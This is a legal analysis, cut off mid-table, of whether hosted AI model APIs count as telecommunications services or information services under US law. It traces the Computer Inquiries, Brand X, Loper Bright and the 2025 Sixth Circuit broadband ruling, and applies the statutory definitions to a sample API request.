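# Are AI Model Providers Common Carriers? Information Services and Telecommunications Services under the 1996 Telecommunications Act

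## The two categories in the 1996 Act and where they came from

Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models over the internet. A software firm that builds a product on one of these models usually does so through a hosted AI API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. The firm opens an account, sends text or images, receives the model's output and pays for what it uses. Providers also turn customers away. May a provider close the firm's account because it dislikes the firm's line of work, or because it is about to launch a competing product?

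Under US law, a business can generally choose its customers, subject to antitrust law, civil-rights law and its contracts. Common carriers are a large exception in communications law because they must serve the public on reasonable terms and without unreasonable discrimination. Federal law imposes this duty on companies that sell a "telecommunications service" but not on those that sell an "information service". The Telecommunications Act of 1996 added both terms to the Communications Act of 1934. No court has yet decided whether a hosted AI API is a telecommunications service or an information service.

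### Common carriage before computers

Long before the telegraph, English courts required ferrymen, carters and innkeepers to serve all comers, and American law extended that duty to the railways. The duty also suited the telegraph well. A merchant handed in a message, named the recipient and paid the posted rate, and the company sent the words as written. The next customer could expect the same service at the same price, even if the operator thought the customer's business disreputable. The telephone company had even less to do with the message, since the caller chose the number and did the talking.

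In 1910 Congress put interstate telegraph and telephone companies under the federal railway regulator, and in 1934 it moved them to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The common-carrier duties are in Title II of the 1934 Act. Its central provision makes it "unlawful for any common carrier to make any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges and practices (U.S. Code, 2011).

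Congress defined common carriers less carefully. The definition in Title 47 of the U.S. Code covers any person "engaged as a common carrier for hire" in interstate communication by wire or radio. Because this is circular, courts have had to rely on a common-law test. The circularity did little harm for thirty years because it was clear which companies were telephone companies.

### The Computer Inquiries

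In the 1960s, firms began to rent out remote access to computers. A customer typed at a terminal, the data went over a telephone line to a large central machine, and the results came back the same way. Because these firms depended on lines leased from telephone companies, it was unclear whether they were in the telephone business themselves. It was also unclear whether the telephone companies, which owned the lines, could go into computing. The FCC opened a proceeding on both questions in 1966 and finished it in 1971.

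That first Computer Inquiry left data processing unregulated, even where a carrier's lines linked the customer to the machine. A service that mainly processed data and only incidentally forwarded messages was also unregulated, but one that mainly forwarded messages and only incidentally processed data counted entirely as communications. Telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own books, staff and equipment, because the FCC feared that they would otherwise subsidise it with telephone revenue and burden their telephone customers.

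Cheap microprocessors made this scheme unworkable within a few years. The 1971 rules assumed one central computer and a simple terminal at the customer's end. By the middle of the decade, some of the processing had moved into the terminals and some into the network, and the FCC had to decide whether AT&T could sell the Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal with some processing ability, as part of a regulated service. The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976 and tried three times to write a lasting definition of data processing. Telephone companies wanted more services classified as communications and computer firms wanted fewer, and every element of the last draft drew criticism.

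The FCC's final decision in the *Second Computer Inquiry* (1980), known as Computer II, replaced the categories of "communications" and "data processing" with "basic" and "enhanced" services.

A basic service provides only transmission capacity, over a path that is "virtually transparent" to the customer's information. The carrier may compress the signal, correct errors, or break a message into packets and hold each one briefly at a switch, since these steps only help deliver the message. Anything beyond this is an enhanced service. The FCC described enhanced services as those that use computer processing to act on the content, code or protocol of the customer's information, give the customer additional or restructured information, or let the customer interact with stored information.

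The threshold for an enhanced service was low. Translating a message from one computer character code into another was enough, even though the meaning stayed the same. Electronic mailboxes, where one person leaves a message in a computer's memory for another to collect later, were enhanced, and so was voice storage inside the telephone network. Time-sharing, in which customers run their own programs on somebody else's computer, was also enhanced. It is probably the closest service in the decision to a hosted AI model. But the FCC let telephone companies keep extras such as call forwarding, speed dialling and directory assistance as part of ordinary telephone service, because these help people make calls without changing what a call is.

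The FCC's reasons were largely practical. It thought that sorting enhanced services one by one would lead to hundreds of adjudications and inconsistent answers. Computer firms were already distorting their products to avoid regulation. Thousands of these firms were competing with one another, and many tailored what they sold to each customer, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to serve everyone alike. The FCC conceded that some enhanced services at the margin looked much like basic ones and that one could plausibly draw the line elsewhere, but it wanted a line that businesses could rely on when investing.

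Enhanced services depended on transmission, so the FCC also required carriers to keep selling it to enhanced-service firms without discrimination. AT&T and GTE, the two companies that the FCC thought big enough to abuse their position, also had to keep their own enhanced services in separate subsidiaries. Common carriage therefore protected computer firms as customers of the telephone company, while the FCC relied on competition to protect the computer firms' own customers. That was a judgment about the computing market of 1980, and it may not hold for AI models, where a handful of companies lead. But the definitions that Congress later based on this decision do not mention competition, so a provider's market power does not by itself change the category of its service.

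In *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FCC's decision. Carriers still had to offer basic transmission under tariff, on equal terms to all customers. Enhanced services remained outside Title II but within the FCC's ancillary authority, its limited power to regulate where necessary to carry out a duty Congress gave it.

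### How the split became a statute

The two categories reached the statute through an antitrust case. In 1982 AT&T settled with the government by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. The court's decree limited what the new regional companies could sell, because they would control lines that rival computer services depended on and would have reason to favour their own services. Jordan (2024), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Former FCC Chief Technologist Scott Jordan*, traces the definitions the decree used to Computer II. Its definition of telecommunications started from the FCC's description of basic service and made explicit that the user chooses the information and that it arrives unchanged. Its definition of information service followed the FCC's definition of enhanced service. Congress adapted both definitions in 1996.

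Jordan wrote the brief to defend the FCC's 2024 broadband rules in court, so it is an advocate's account. Its explanation of where the 1996 categories came from still seems reliable. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) took the opposite side in the broadband dispute but also gave "significant weight" to the pre-1996 precedent in reading the 1996 definitions. Jordan also recounts that the FCC concluded in late 1996 that all the services it had previously classed as enhanced were now information services.

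The definitions are in section 153 of Title 47, and they build on one another.

**Telecommunications** (paragraph 50) means carrying information "of the user's choosing" between points that the user picks, "without change in the form or content" along the way. The last condition compares the information sent with the information received, so a digital telephone network can turn speech into numbers, compress them and rebuild the sound at the far end and still provide telecommunications.

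**Telecommunications service** (paragraph 53) is the offering of telecommunications "for a fee directly to the public", or to classes of users wide enough to make it effectively available to the public, "regardless of the facilities used". A bank that runs a private network between its own branches doesn't provide a telecommunications service, because it sells nothing to the public. A company that leases all its lines and resells them to the public does, since the definition doesn't depend on who owns the lines.

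A **telecommunications carrier** (paragraph 51) is any provider of telecommunications services except "aggregators", such as hotels that make telephones available to their guests. More importantly, under the same paragraph, federal law treats a carrier as a common carrier only for the telecommunications services it provides. Carrier status therefore does not cover a company's other activities, and owning a telephone network does not make a firm a common carrier in its AI business.

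**Information service** (paragraph 24) is the offering of a "capability" for doing something with information "via telecommunications". Congress listed eight verbs: generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing and making available. They overlap, and a service needs only one of them. Congress also named electronic publishing as an example. Because the definition refers to a "capability", the test is what the customer can do with the service, whether or not a given customer does it. The words "via telecommunications" mean that an information service reaches customers over somebody's transmission but is not itself transmission. Jordan compares this to Netflix sending out films on DVD, where the Postal Service's business of carrying the discs was clearly separate from Netflix's business of supplying the films.

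In its 2018 order, the FCC illustrated the eight verbs with examples, mentioning cloud computing and machine learning under "transforming" and "processing." This is suggestive but not a ruling on AI, because the FCC was classifying internet access and cited machine learning as one use of an internet connection.

The definition of information service ends with the management exception, which excludes any use of the eight capabilities to run a telecommunications system or manage a telecommunications service. Without it, almost nothing would count as telecommunications, because modern networks constantly store, process and retrieve information just to route calls. Jordan treats the exception as the successor to the FCC's old allowance for call forwarding and similar features. Processing that helps a carrier provide transmission is part of the telecommunications service, while the same kind of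 processing sold to customers for its own sake is an information service.

When Ann calls Bob, she specifies the points of the transmission by dialling his number, she chooses the words, and they reach him unchanged. The telephone company offers this to the public for a fee, so it is selling a telecommunications service. Its switches look up Bob's number in a database, but the management exception covers this lookup because it helps run the network.

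Now suppose that Bob is out and Ann leaves a message. The company stores it, and Bob later retrieves it, perhaps skipping, saving or deleting it. He is using a capability for storing and retrieving information over a telephone line, and he wants the storage itself, which does nothing to help carry the call. The voicemail box is therefore an information service, as voice storage was an enhanced service in 1980. The company is a common carrier for the call but not for the mailbox, although Ann and Bob may think of both as "the phone" and the charges may appear on a single bill.

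### One category or the other

Nothing in the Act expressly limits a service to one category. Read literally, the Act could arguably place a service in both. Every information service reaches its customers "via telecommunications", so one might say that its provider offers the public telecommunications with something added, and owes carrier duties for the transmission part.

The FCC rejected this reading in a 1998 report to Congress, which lawyers call the Stevens Report after Senator Ted Stevens. It concluded that the categories are mutually exclusive. A company that offers the public plain transmission sells a telecommunications service, while one that offers transmission bound up with the capabilities in the list sells an information service. Using telecommunications to deliver an information service does not also make the company a carrier. The FCC mainly worried that counting the transmission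 inside an information service separately would turn nearly every online business into a telecommunications carrier, which Congress had given no sign of wanting.

The report's main example was dial-up internet access. Jordan describes how a household bought its telephone line from the telephone company and separately bought internet access from a firm such as AOL, which answered the incoming calls with banks of modems and bundled in email, web hosting and a customised home page. The telephone company was a carrier, while AOL sold an information service because its subscribers could use it to acquire and retrieve information. The report classified services by the functions offered to the customer, regardless of the equipment used to provide them. On that basis, the FCC thought that some calls made over the internet from one ordinary telephone to another looked like telecommunications services,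 despite the computing involved, but it put off a final ruling.

The FCC kept the two categories separate when it later moved broadband from one to the other and back. Some services fit neither category. A company that carries data for a few customers that it selects and negotiates with individually may provide telecommunications without offering a telecommunications service, because it does not hold itself out to the public. Hosted AI APIs will rarely fall into this group, because nearly anyone with a credit card can sign up for them.

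The label determines which duties a provider has. A telecommunications service falls under Title II, which requires the provider to furnish service on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates, and avoid unreasonable discrimination, unless the FCC waives some of these duties. An information service falls under Title I, the general part of the Act, which contains no such duties and leaves the FCC with its ancillary authority. The FCC cannot give a service a mix of the two labels because it is hard to classify. If the first label applied to the software firm with the closed account, the provider would have to justify its refusal to a federal regulator, and cutting off a customer to clear the way for a competing product would be hard to justify. Under the second, communications law would give the firm no right to the account, and it would have to rely on its contract, antitrust law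 or whatever state law provides.

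## Who decides the category: Brand X and the end of deference

Suppose the software firm with the closed account complains to the FCC, and the FCC declares that hosted AI APIs are telecommunications services. The provider would go to court, and the result would depend partly on the definitions and partly on how far judges have to accept the FCC's view of them. For forty years judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently, a practice known as deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024. The effect on the two categories is clearest in the long dispute over broadband internet access, which the FCC has moved between them three times.

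### Cable internet and the word "offering"

Around 2000, cable companies sold fast internet access over their television lines. Unlike the dial-up providers, they owned the wire into the house, which made them look more like carriers. In March 2002 the FCC ruled that they were not carriers. In its view, a subscriber bought one integrated service for browsing, email and moving files, and the wire was just part of it. The FCC relied on the analysis of dial-up access in its 1998 report, and it found nothing in the definitions that made ownership of the wire matter.

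Several parties challenged the ruling, and a lottery sent the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2000 that court had held, in a dispute between AT&T and the city of Portland, that cable internet included a telecommunications service. The FCC had not been a party to that case. The Ninth Circuit followed that precedent and struck down this part of the FCC's ruling. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), usually called Brand X.

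Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority and applied the two-step test from *Chevron* (1984). Under that test, a court enforced the statute if it plainly settled the question, and otherwise accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. The test rested on the theory that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, it intends the agency to fill the gap, because doing so involves policy choices that agencies are better equipped to make than courts.

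The Supreme Court justices agreed that cable internet was an information service, but disagreed about whether the cable companies also sold a telecommunications service, the transmission along the wire. The answer depended on the word "offering" in the definition. Justice Thomas thought that a company could sensibly be said to offer only its finished product, as a car dealer is said to offer cars and not engines and chassis. If some people do say that the dealer also offers engines and chassis, this shows only that the word has two ordinary uses. The statute was therefore unclear, and the FCC could pick either use if its choice was reasonable.

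The majority found the choice reasonable because subscribers always used the wire together with the information processing that came with internet access, and that access could not work without the wire. Lawyers call such a service an integrated offering and classify it as a whole. Thomas applied the same reasoning to telephone companies, which offer customers calls and do not separately offer them switches or copper.

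Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In his best-known argument, recounted by the Quello Center at Michigan State University, he compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to the door but denies that it offers delivery. Scalia conceded that people often describe a product as a whole, but he thought the wire, like the delivery, was still a recognisable part of what the customer was getting. The majority replied that whether two parts have merged into one product depends on how the technology works, and that this was for the FCC to judge.

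I would not put much weight on either analogy, since the outcome did not depend on which was better. The majority held that the FCC's reading was reasonable, and it expressly left standing the Ninth Circuit's view that the *best* reading was the opposite.

The Court also decided when a court's earlier reading of a statute binds an agency. The Ninth Circuit had assumed that its Portland ruling bound it whatever the FCC later said. Thomas held that a court's earlier reading blocked an agency's later one only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. The Portland judges had said what they thought the Act meant without finding it unambiguous, so the FCC could adopt the opposite reading if it was reasonable, and the courts had to follow it. Otherwise, Thomas reasoned, the meaning of a statute would depend on whether the court or the agency ruled first. Scalia objected that this made court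 decisions "subject to reversal by executive officers."

An agency could also change its interpretation without losing deference. It had to explain the change, and a court could strike down an unexplained reversal as arbitrary, but the Supreme Court gave a change of administration as an example of a good reason to reconsider.

### Three reversals

The FCC soon used that freedom, extending the 2002 reasoning to internet access over telephone lines in 2005, power lines in 2006 and mobile networks in 2007. The next dispute was over net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block, slow or favour websites for its own reasons. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could impose rules of this kind only on common carriers, so the FCC had to reclassify broadband if it wanted them.

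The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) sets out the sequence that followed, which the decision itself ended.

| FCC ruling | Category for broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 as reasonable |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 as permissible |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019 as permissible |
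| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit set it aside in 2025 as a misreading of the Act |

Congress did not change the definitions during this period. The reversals of 2015, 2018 and 2024 each came from an FCC with a new majority after the presidency had changed parties. The D.C. Circuit's seemingly contradictory rulings of 2016 and 2019 were consistent under *Chevron*, because the court did not have to decide which category was right in either case. Anyone who cites the 2016 ruling as proof that broadband is a telecommunications service, or the 2019 ruling as proof that it isn't, claims more than the court decided.

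How a company sold transmission also affected its classification. In 1998 the FCC had classified DSL, which sends fast data over ordinary telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. The telephone company only carried the customer's data, unaltered, to a place the customer chose, often a separate internet provider. By 2005 the FCC was considering companies that sold the line and internet access together, and it classified the package as an information service.

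When the D.C. Circuit declined in 2017 to rehear the challenge to the FCC's 2015 order, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, dissented on the basis of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic and political significance. Kavanaugh thought that making broadband companies common carriers was such a matter and that Congress had not clearly authorised it.

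### The end of deference

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries regulation. Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how courts review agencies and requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts noted that the act requires courts to defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices but contains no such requirement for questions of law.

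Roberts also rejected *Chevron*'s theory that a gap in a statute shows Congress wanted an agency to fill it, because Congress may have left the gap by accident or never considered the question. Courts often interpret unclear statutes in cases that don't involve an agency, and they settle on the best reading they can find. He saw no reason for them to do less when an agency is a party. He wrote that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible," so a court can't uphold an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

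The government had defended deference on the grounds that agencies know their subjects, that a single agency gives the whole country one answer, and that choosing between readings is often a matter of policy. Roberts answered that courts already decide technical cases with help from the parties, that uniformity has little value if the uniform answer is wrong, and that Congress can amend a statute if it dislikes the interpretation. Justice Elena Kagan dissented with the other two liberal justices, although Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took part in only one of the two joined cases. Kagan argued that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question, and somebody then has to make a choice.

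Broadband is a fair test of that disagreement. The nine justices who decided Brand X in 2005 and many appeals judges since have divided over the same few lines of the statute. The end of deference won't make judges agree, but it moves the disagreement from successive administrations to different courts of appeals and makes each answer much harder to undo.

Roberts singled out the *Brand X* rule as one of the worst features of the old system because it forced judges to follow an agency's reading of a statute even when a precedent had read it differently. Thomas, who had written that rule, joined the majority in *Loper Bright* and wrote separately to argue that deference was also unconstitutional.

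### How the Sixth Circuit read the Act

The FCC's 2024 order reached the courts just as the rules for reviewing it changed. Industry associations challenged it around the country, and a federal judicial panel consolidated the cases in the Sixth Circuit. In August 2024 a panel of that court suspended the order, reasoning that classifying broadband was likely a major question and that the Act likely did not give the FCC clear authority to answer it. On January 2, 2025, a different panel struck the order down on a simpler ground, holding that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the Act.

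The Sixth Circuit first had to decide whether it was free to interpret the Act. The industry argued that *Brand X* had already settled the matter in its favour. The judges disagreed. *Loper Bright* preserves earlier holdings that "specific agency actions" were lawful, but the FCC's 2024 order was a different action from the 2002 ruling that the Supreme Court approved in 2005.

The court then used dictionaries from the 1990s to interpret "capability" in the phrase "offering of a capability" as a power or ability. A company therefore provides an information service if it gives customers the ability to do any one of the things on the statutory list, even if it doesn't process or store anything itself. Broadband qualified because it gives customers a capability for "retrieving" information, such as a film from Netflix's computers or a page from Google's.

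The FCC had disagreed, arguing that Netflix and Google provided information services while the broadband company only carried data between them and the customer. Everyone in the case accepted that Netflix and Google provided information services. The FCC's lists of what online companies do for their users included "machine learning capabilities" in both 2018 and 2024, although it held opposite views on broadband in those years. This suggests that the classification of machine learning was never part of the dispute. Nobody contested that classification, so the court did not rule on it.

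The court thought the rest of the 1996 Act supported the same reading. Section 230, best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, includes in one of its definitions an "information service" that "provides access to the Internet". The FCC replied that this definition applies only within section 230. The judges agreed that the defined term was limited to that section, but saw no reason for the ordinary words in its definition to mean something different there. They also thought it strange that Congress would praise the internet's freedom from regulation and, in the same statute, put internet access under Title II.

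The court looked to the history in Computer II and the FCC's 1998 report, both of which treated interaction with stored information as more than basic transmission. The FCC had classed internet access as an information service from soon after the Act until 2015, and *Loper Bright* gives extra weight to a reading that an agency adopted early and kept. Because an information service reaches its customers "via telecommunications", the judges also thought that a service combining transmission with one of the listed capabilities naturally belongs entirely in the information category.

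The FCC's strongest objection was that if the ability to retrieve information from someone else is enough, a telephone line also qualifies as an information service, because a caller can ring a friend and ask a question. The court answered that a friend's thought is not "information" under the statute until someone has recorded it in some form, and that a telephone company merely transmits what the speaker creates. Voicemail and call menus involve stored information, but the judges treated them as extras that do not change the category of the call itself.

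This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Free Press (2025), an advocacy group that had joined the case to defend the order, pointed out in *Why Free Press Isn't Taking the Title II Fight to the Supreme Court* that telephone calls now travel as binary code too, and that much internet traffic is live speech. It also argued that the dial-up and early cable services of the 1990s came with the provider's own email, message boards and other content, so the FCC's early rulings have little bearing on modern broadband. These are serious objections to the result on broadband, but they do little to help someone who wants to classify AI models as telecommunications, because Free Press's argument depends on separating the company that carries data from the companies at the far end, which include model providers.

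Broadband companies also run domain-name lookup, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a computer, and caching, which keeps copies of popular material close to users. The industry had long argued that these features by themselves made broadband an information service, while the FCC maintained that they help to run the network and so fall under the management exception. The Sixth Circuit didn't address this dispute because it had already found that broadband offers a capability for retrieving information. Its decision therefore gives no guidance on how far the management exception extends.

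In February 2025, Free Press and three other groups asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case, and it refused. On August 8, the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review, they announced in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) that they would not do so. Free Press said it thought the Sixth Circuit was wrong but expected to lose at the Supreme Court, in part because Kavanaugh had already made his views known. It also feared that the justices would use the case to expand the major questions doctrine, which the Sixth Circuit had avoided. By then the FCC, under a Republican chairman, had deleted the rules.

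Because the four groups stopped there, the Sixth Circuit's reading remained the leading one, though it does not bind other appeals courts. Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of the groups, said that the reading conflicted with the holdings of two other circuits and that he expected to bring the issue to the Supreme Court in a later case. The Ninth Circuit may be the most interesting place to try. Its Portland decision gave cable internet the opposite classification as the best reading of the Act, and *Brand X* displaced that reading only because of deference to the FCC. A lawyer there could now argue that Portland is good law again, although a court could reject that argument because of what has happened since.

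### What an FCC ruling is still worth

The FCC has lost the power to choose between readings. It can still influence a court in several ways.

*Loper Bright* did not reopen cases that agencies had won under *Chevron*, and a party who wants to overturn one needs a better reason than that the court deferred to the agency. The Sixth Circuit's treatment of *Brand X* shows how little this may protect agencies in practice. If the holding covers only the order that the Supreme Court reviewed, it does not help an agency that issues a new one.

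A court will also consider the agency's views. The Supreme Court went back to a standard from 1944, under which the weight of those views depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Views that rest on facts within the agency's expertise may be especially informative. An FCC finding about how prompts travel from a customer to a data centre would probably carry weight. The FCC's opinion on whether this amounts to an "offering" of telecommunications would carry less, and less still if the agency had recently held the opposite.

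Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion in a statute. Courts must respect that grant, but they decide how far it goes. For mobile services, for example, the Act lets the FCC define "the public switched network" by regulation, and the FCC defined it to cover internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. In the broadband case, the Sixth Circuit held that the phrase meant the telephone network when Congress adopted it in 1993, and that the power to define it did not include the power to change its meaning that much. The definitions of telecommunications service and information service contain no such grant, so the FCC has even less room to interpret them.

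The last change concerns ordinary trial courts. The Hobbs Act gives the federal appeals courts exclusive power to "determine the validity" of most FCC orders and gives challengers 60 days to file, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. Many courts had concluded that, after those 60 days, a trial court had to apply the FCC's interpretation even if it was wrong.

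This rule affected McLaughlin Chiropractic, a medical practice that sued the drug distributor McKesson over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the relevant statute did not cover faxes received through online services. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Rules Hobbs Act Does Not Bind District Courts* (2025), the trial court treated that ruling as binding and broke up the class of plaintiffs because they could not separate online faxes from the rest, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in June 2025. It held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute for themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025). The case went back to the trial court that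 August.

An FCC ruling would no longer settle the classification of AI APIs for either providers or customers. If the FCC declared them telecommunications services and no provider challenged the order in time, a provider that a customer later sued could still argue that the FCC was wrong. If the FCC declared them information services, a customer could still ask a trial court to find that the provider was a carrier.

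### The same ruling in 2006 and 2026

If hosted AI APIs had existed in 2006 and the FCC had declared them telecommunications services, a provider could have challenged the order in a federal appeals court. The court would first have asked whether the Act clearly ruled out the FCC's reading. The provider would have pointed to the definition of telecommunications, which requires information to arrive "without change in the form or content", and argued that a model's answer is something new. The FCC would have replied that it was classifying only the carriage of prompts and answers, and that the Supreme Court had just found the word "offering" ambiguous in *Brand X*. If a company can reasonably be said to offer only the finished product, perhaps it can also reasonably be said to offer the parts.

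The FCC might well have lost even then. An API customer usually has its own internet connection, so the provider supplies little transmission itself. But the FCC would have needed only to persuade the court that its reading was reasonable. Its earlier statements to the contrary would not have counted against it if it explained the change, and an earlier court decision for the providers would have blocked its reading only if that court had found the Act clear. If the FCC had won, a later FCC could have reversed the order, and the court might have upheld the reversal too.

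In 2026, judges would start with the Act and look for its best meaning. They would consider the FCC's view, but a new position on AI would have almost none of the qualities that give an agency's view weight under the 1944 Skidmore standard. The FCC's treatment of time-sharing in Computer II and its two mentions of machine learning support the opposite position. A court could treat those older statements as better evidence of the Act's meaning than the new order, which would make the FCC's own history the provider's strongest evidence.

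The major questions doctrine would probably matter less than its prominence suggests. In 2006 it was only a theme in a few decisions, and a provider could have used it mainly to argue against deference. In 2026 it is an independent rule, and putting the AI industry under common-carrier regulation would almost certainly qualify as a major question if regulating broadband did. But a court that finds the Act clear does not need the doctrine, as the January 2025 decision shows. It would become important if the judges thought the textual question was close, because the FCC would then lose for lack of clear authorisation. It would have little bearing on an order declaring AI APIs to be *information* services, since the FCC would not be claiming a large new power. It also does not fit easily where a customer sues a provider directly, because no agency is claiming any power.

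It now also matters whether a court or the FCC classifies a service first. Under *Brand X*, the FCC could replace a court's reading of an unclear provision with its own. Today, if an appeals court holds that a hosted AI API belongs in one category, the FCC can't override that holding with a new order. Within that circuit, only the full appeals court, the Supreme Court or Congress could change it. The first appeals court to classify an AI model may do so in an ordinary dispute over a closed account, to which the FCC is not a party.

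## Applying the definitions to a hosted AI model, step by step

The definitions depend on what the provider does with the customer's information, so a judge classifying an AI API in a dispute over a closed account would need to know what happens to a request. Suppose the software firm sells a tool that drafts replies to customer emails. For each email, its program sends the provider 1,200 tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models work with. The first 1,000 are instructions that never change, and the last 200 are the email. The provider sends back a draft of 400 tokens.

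### The path of one request

The firm's computer encrypts the request, breaks it into packets and addresses them to the provider. The firm's broadband company passes them on, usually through other networks, to a data centre that the provider owns or rents. The firm pays for its broadband, and the provider pays separately for its connection to the internet.

The request contains a secret key that identifies the firm's account. OpenAI also lets a customer name an organisation and a project in the request, and counts the usage against them. According to OpenAI's guide to rate limits, a valid key may not give access to a model that the firm's staff can see in their own dashboard. If the provider has closed the account, the request stops at this step.

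The provider then checks whether the firm has used up its allowance. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a "token bucket" method, in which the allowance refills continuously instead of resetting every minute. The lowest standard limits it lists for the Claude Fable 5 models are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute, each applied separately. With answers of 400 tokens, the firm would reach the output limit at 250 requests a minute, well before either of the others. OpenAI can also refuse a request from a customer who is within the limits if the model is overloaded or the customer's traffic has grown too quickly.

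Many providers also automatically check the text of a request for uses they prohibit. If the request passes, the provider's software sends it to machines that have the model loaded and capacity to spare, a step called load balancing. The machines usually process it at the same time as other customers' requests, since AI chips are more efficient when they handle many at once.

The model processes the 1,200 tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this about 400 times. Because of the randomness, the same email might get a different reply the next day. If the firm uses caching, the provider saves its work on the 1,000 standing tokens and reuses it for the next email.

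The provider may also check the reply before sending it back over the internet, often a few words at a time. It charges for input and output tokens, usually at different prices. OpenAI's responses include a request ID and the processing time in milliseconds.

### Transmission between points the user specifies

Telecommunications is the transmission of information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without change in form or content. The closest FCC ruling on whether an internet company provides telecommunications concerns Free World Dialup, a free service that pulver.com offered to people with broadband connections. Members could call each other over the internet using five- or six-digit numbers that Pulver assigned. If Ann wanted to call Bob, her device sent an invitation to Pulver's server, which checked whether Bob was online, found his current internet address and passed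 the invitation on. The two devices then connected directly, and Pulver had almost no further role in the call.

In its 2004 Pulver order, which answered the company's petition for a declaratory ruling, the FCC concluded that the service was not telecommunications, mainly because Pulver transmitted nothing. Members used their own broadband connections. Pulver's server also had an internet connection, but the FCC thought this irrelevant because a company can use telecommunications without providing any. One commenter argued that the service was telecommunications because it didn't change the form or content of members' information. The FCC answered that Pulver gave members new information, such as whether somebody was online and at what address.

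Both reasons also apply to an AI API. The firm supplies its own broadband, as Pulver's members did. If a notice that Bob is online counts as new information, a 400-token reply to an email must count too.

Broadband companies carry the tokens between the firm and the provider, so the provider is a party to the transmission and not its carrier, just as a shop that answers its telephone isn't a telephone company. A lawyer for the firm could try to find telecommunications in the exchange by splitting it in two, because the provider receives the 1,200 tokens exactly as the firm sent them, and the firm receives the 400 tokens exactly as the provider sent them. The tokens do arrive unchanged both ways, but the broadband companies provide that transmission.

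The lawyer could also say that the firm chose the reply by asking for it, as a broadband subscriber chooses a web page without having written it. But the broadband company only delivers a page that already exists, while the AI provider's machines produce the reply's 400 tokens after the firm asks, and the firm can't know in advance what they will be.

Providers might raise a weaker objection, that the user hasn't specified a point because the firm specifies only a domain name and the provider's software picks the machine. Peha (2024), in *Brief of Former FCC Chief Technologist Jon M. Peha as Amicus Curiae*, answered a similar argument about broadband. He noted that a caller who dials a toll-free number specifies the end point, even though the call can go to any of several call centres. The firm would probably win on this element, but it must meet the others as well.

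The Pulver order is an imperfect precedent. The FCC confined it to free communication between members with broadband, and declined to classify calls that reached the ordinary telephone network. The vote was divided. Copps, in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Dissenting*, objected that "we leap before we look" because the FCC hadn't worked out the consequences for law enforcement, universal service and public safety. Abernathy (2004), in *Statement of Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy*, thought there could be "no legitimate argument" that the service was a telecommunications service. A court today would follow the order only as far as its reasoning persuades. Still, Pulver's product led to a live conversation between two people, which is much closer to a telephone call than an API request is.

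### The fee and the public

The FCC also kept Pulver out of Title II because a telecommunications service is one offered for a fee, and Free World Dialup was free. Model providers can't use this defence.

AI model providers also can't easily deny that they serve the public. Anthropic automatically places customers in usage tiers based on their usage history and account standing, and publishes the standard limits for each tier. Its largest customers arrange their limits with its staff, but that probably doesn't make the standard tiers private deals.

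The fee must, however, be for telecommunications. If the firm sends the same 1,200 tokens to a cheaper model, it pays less, although the transmission to the data centre is the same. The provider is charging for the model's processing, not for transmission, so a court could find that it offers no telecommunications service even though it sells to the public for a fee.

Much depends on the transmission question. A provider that carried its customers' information unchanged, at these prices and on these terms, would be a common carrier even if it rented its data centres and network connections.

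### The eight verbs

An information service offers the capability to do at least one of eight things with information. Besides Pulver, the most useful precedent is the FCC's *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019), a ruling on text messages adopted in December 2018. Twilio, which lets businesses send texts from their software, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge had asked the FCC to put texting under Title II. The FCC refused and classified texting as an information service.

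The table compares the functions the FCC relied on in the two rulings with those of a hosted AI API. The last column is an inference from the definitions, since neither ruling dealt with AI.

| Verb | Free World Dialup (2004) | Text messages (2018) | Hosted AI API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Not relied on | Not relied on | Writing the 400-token reply |
| Acquiring | Learning who is online | Named without a clear example | Obtaining an answer from the model |
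| Storing | Keeping member details and voicemail | Holding a message while a phone is off | Caching the standing instructions |
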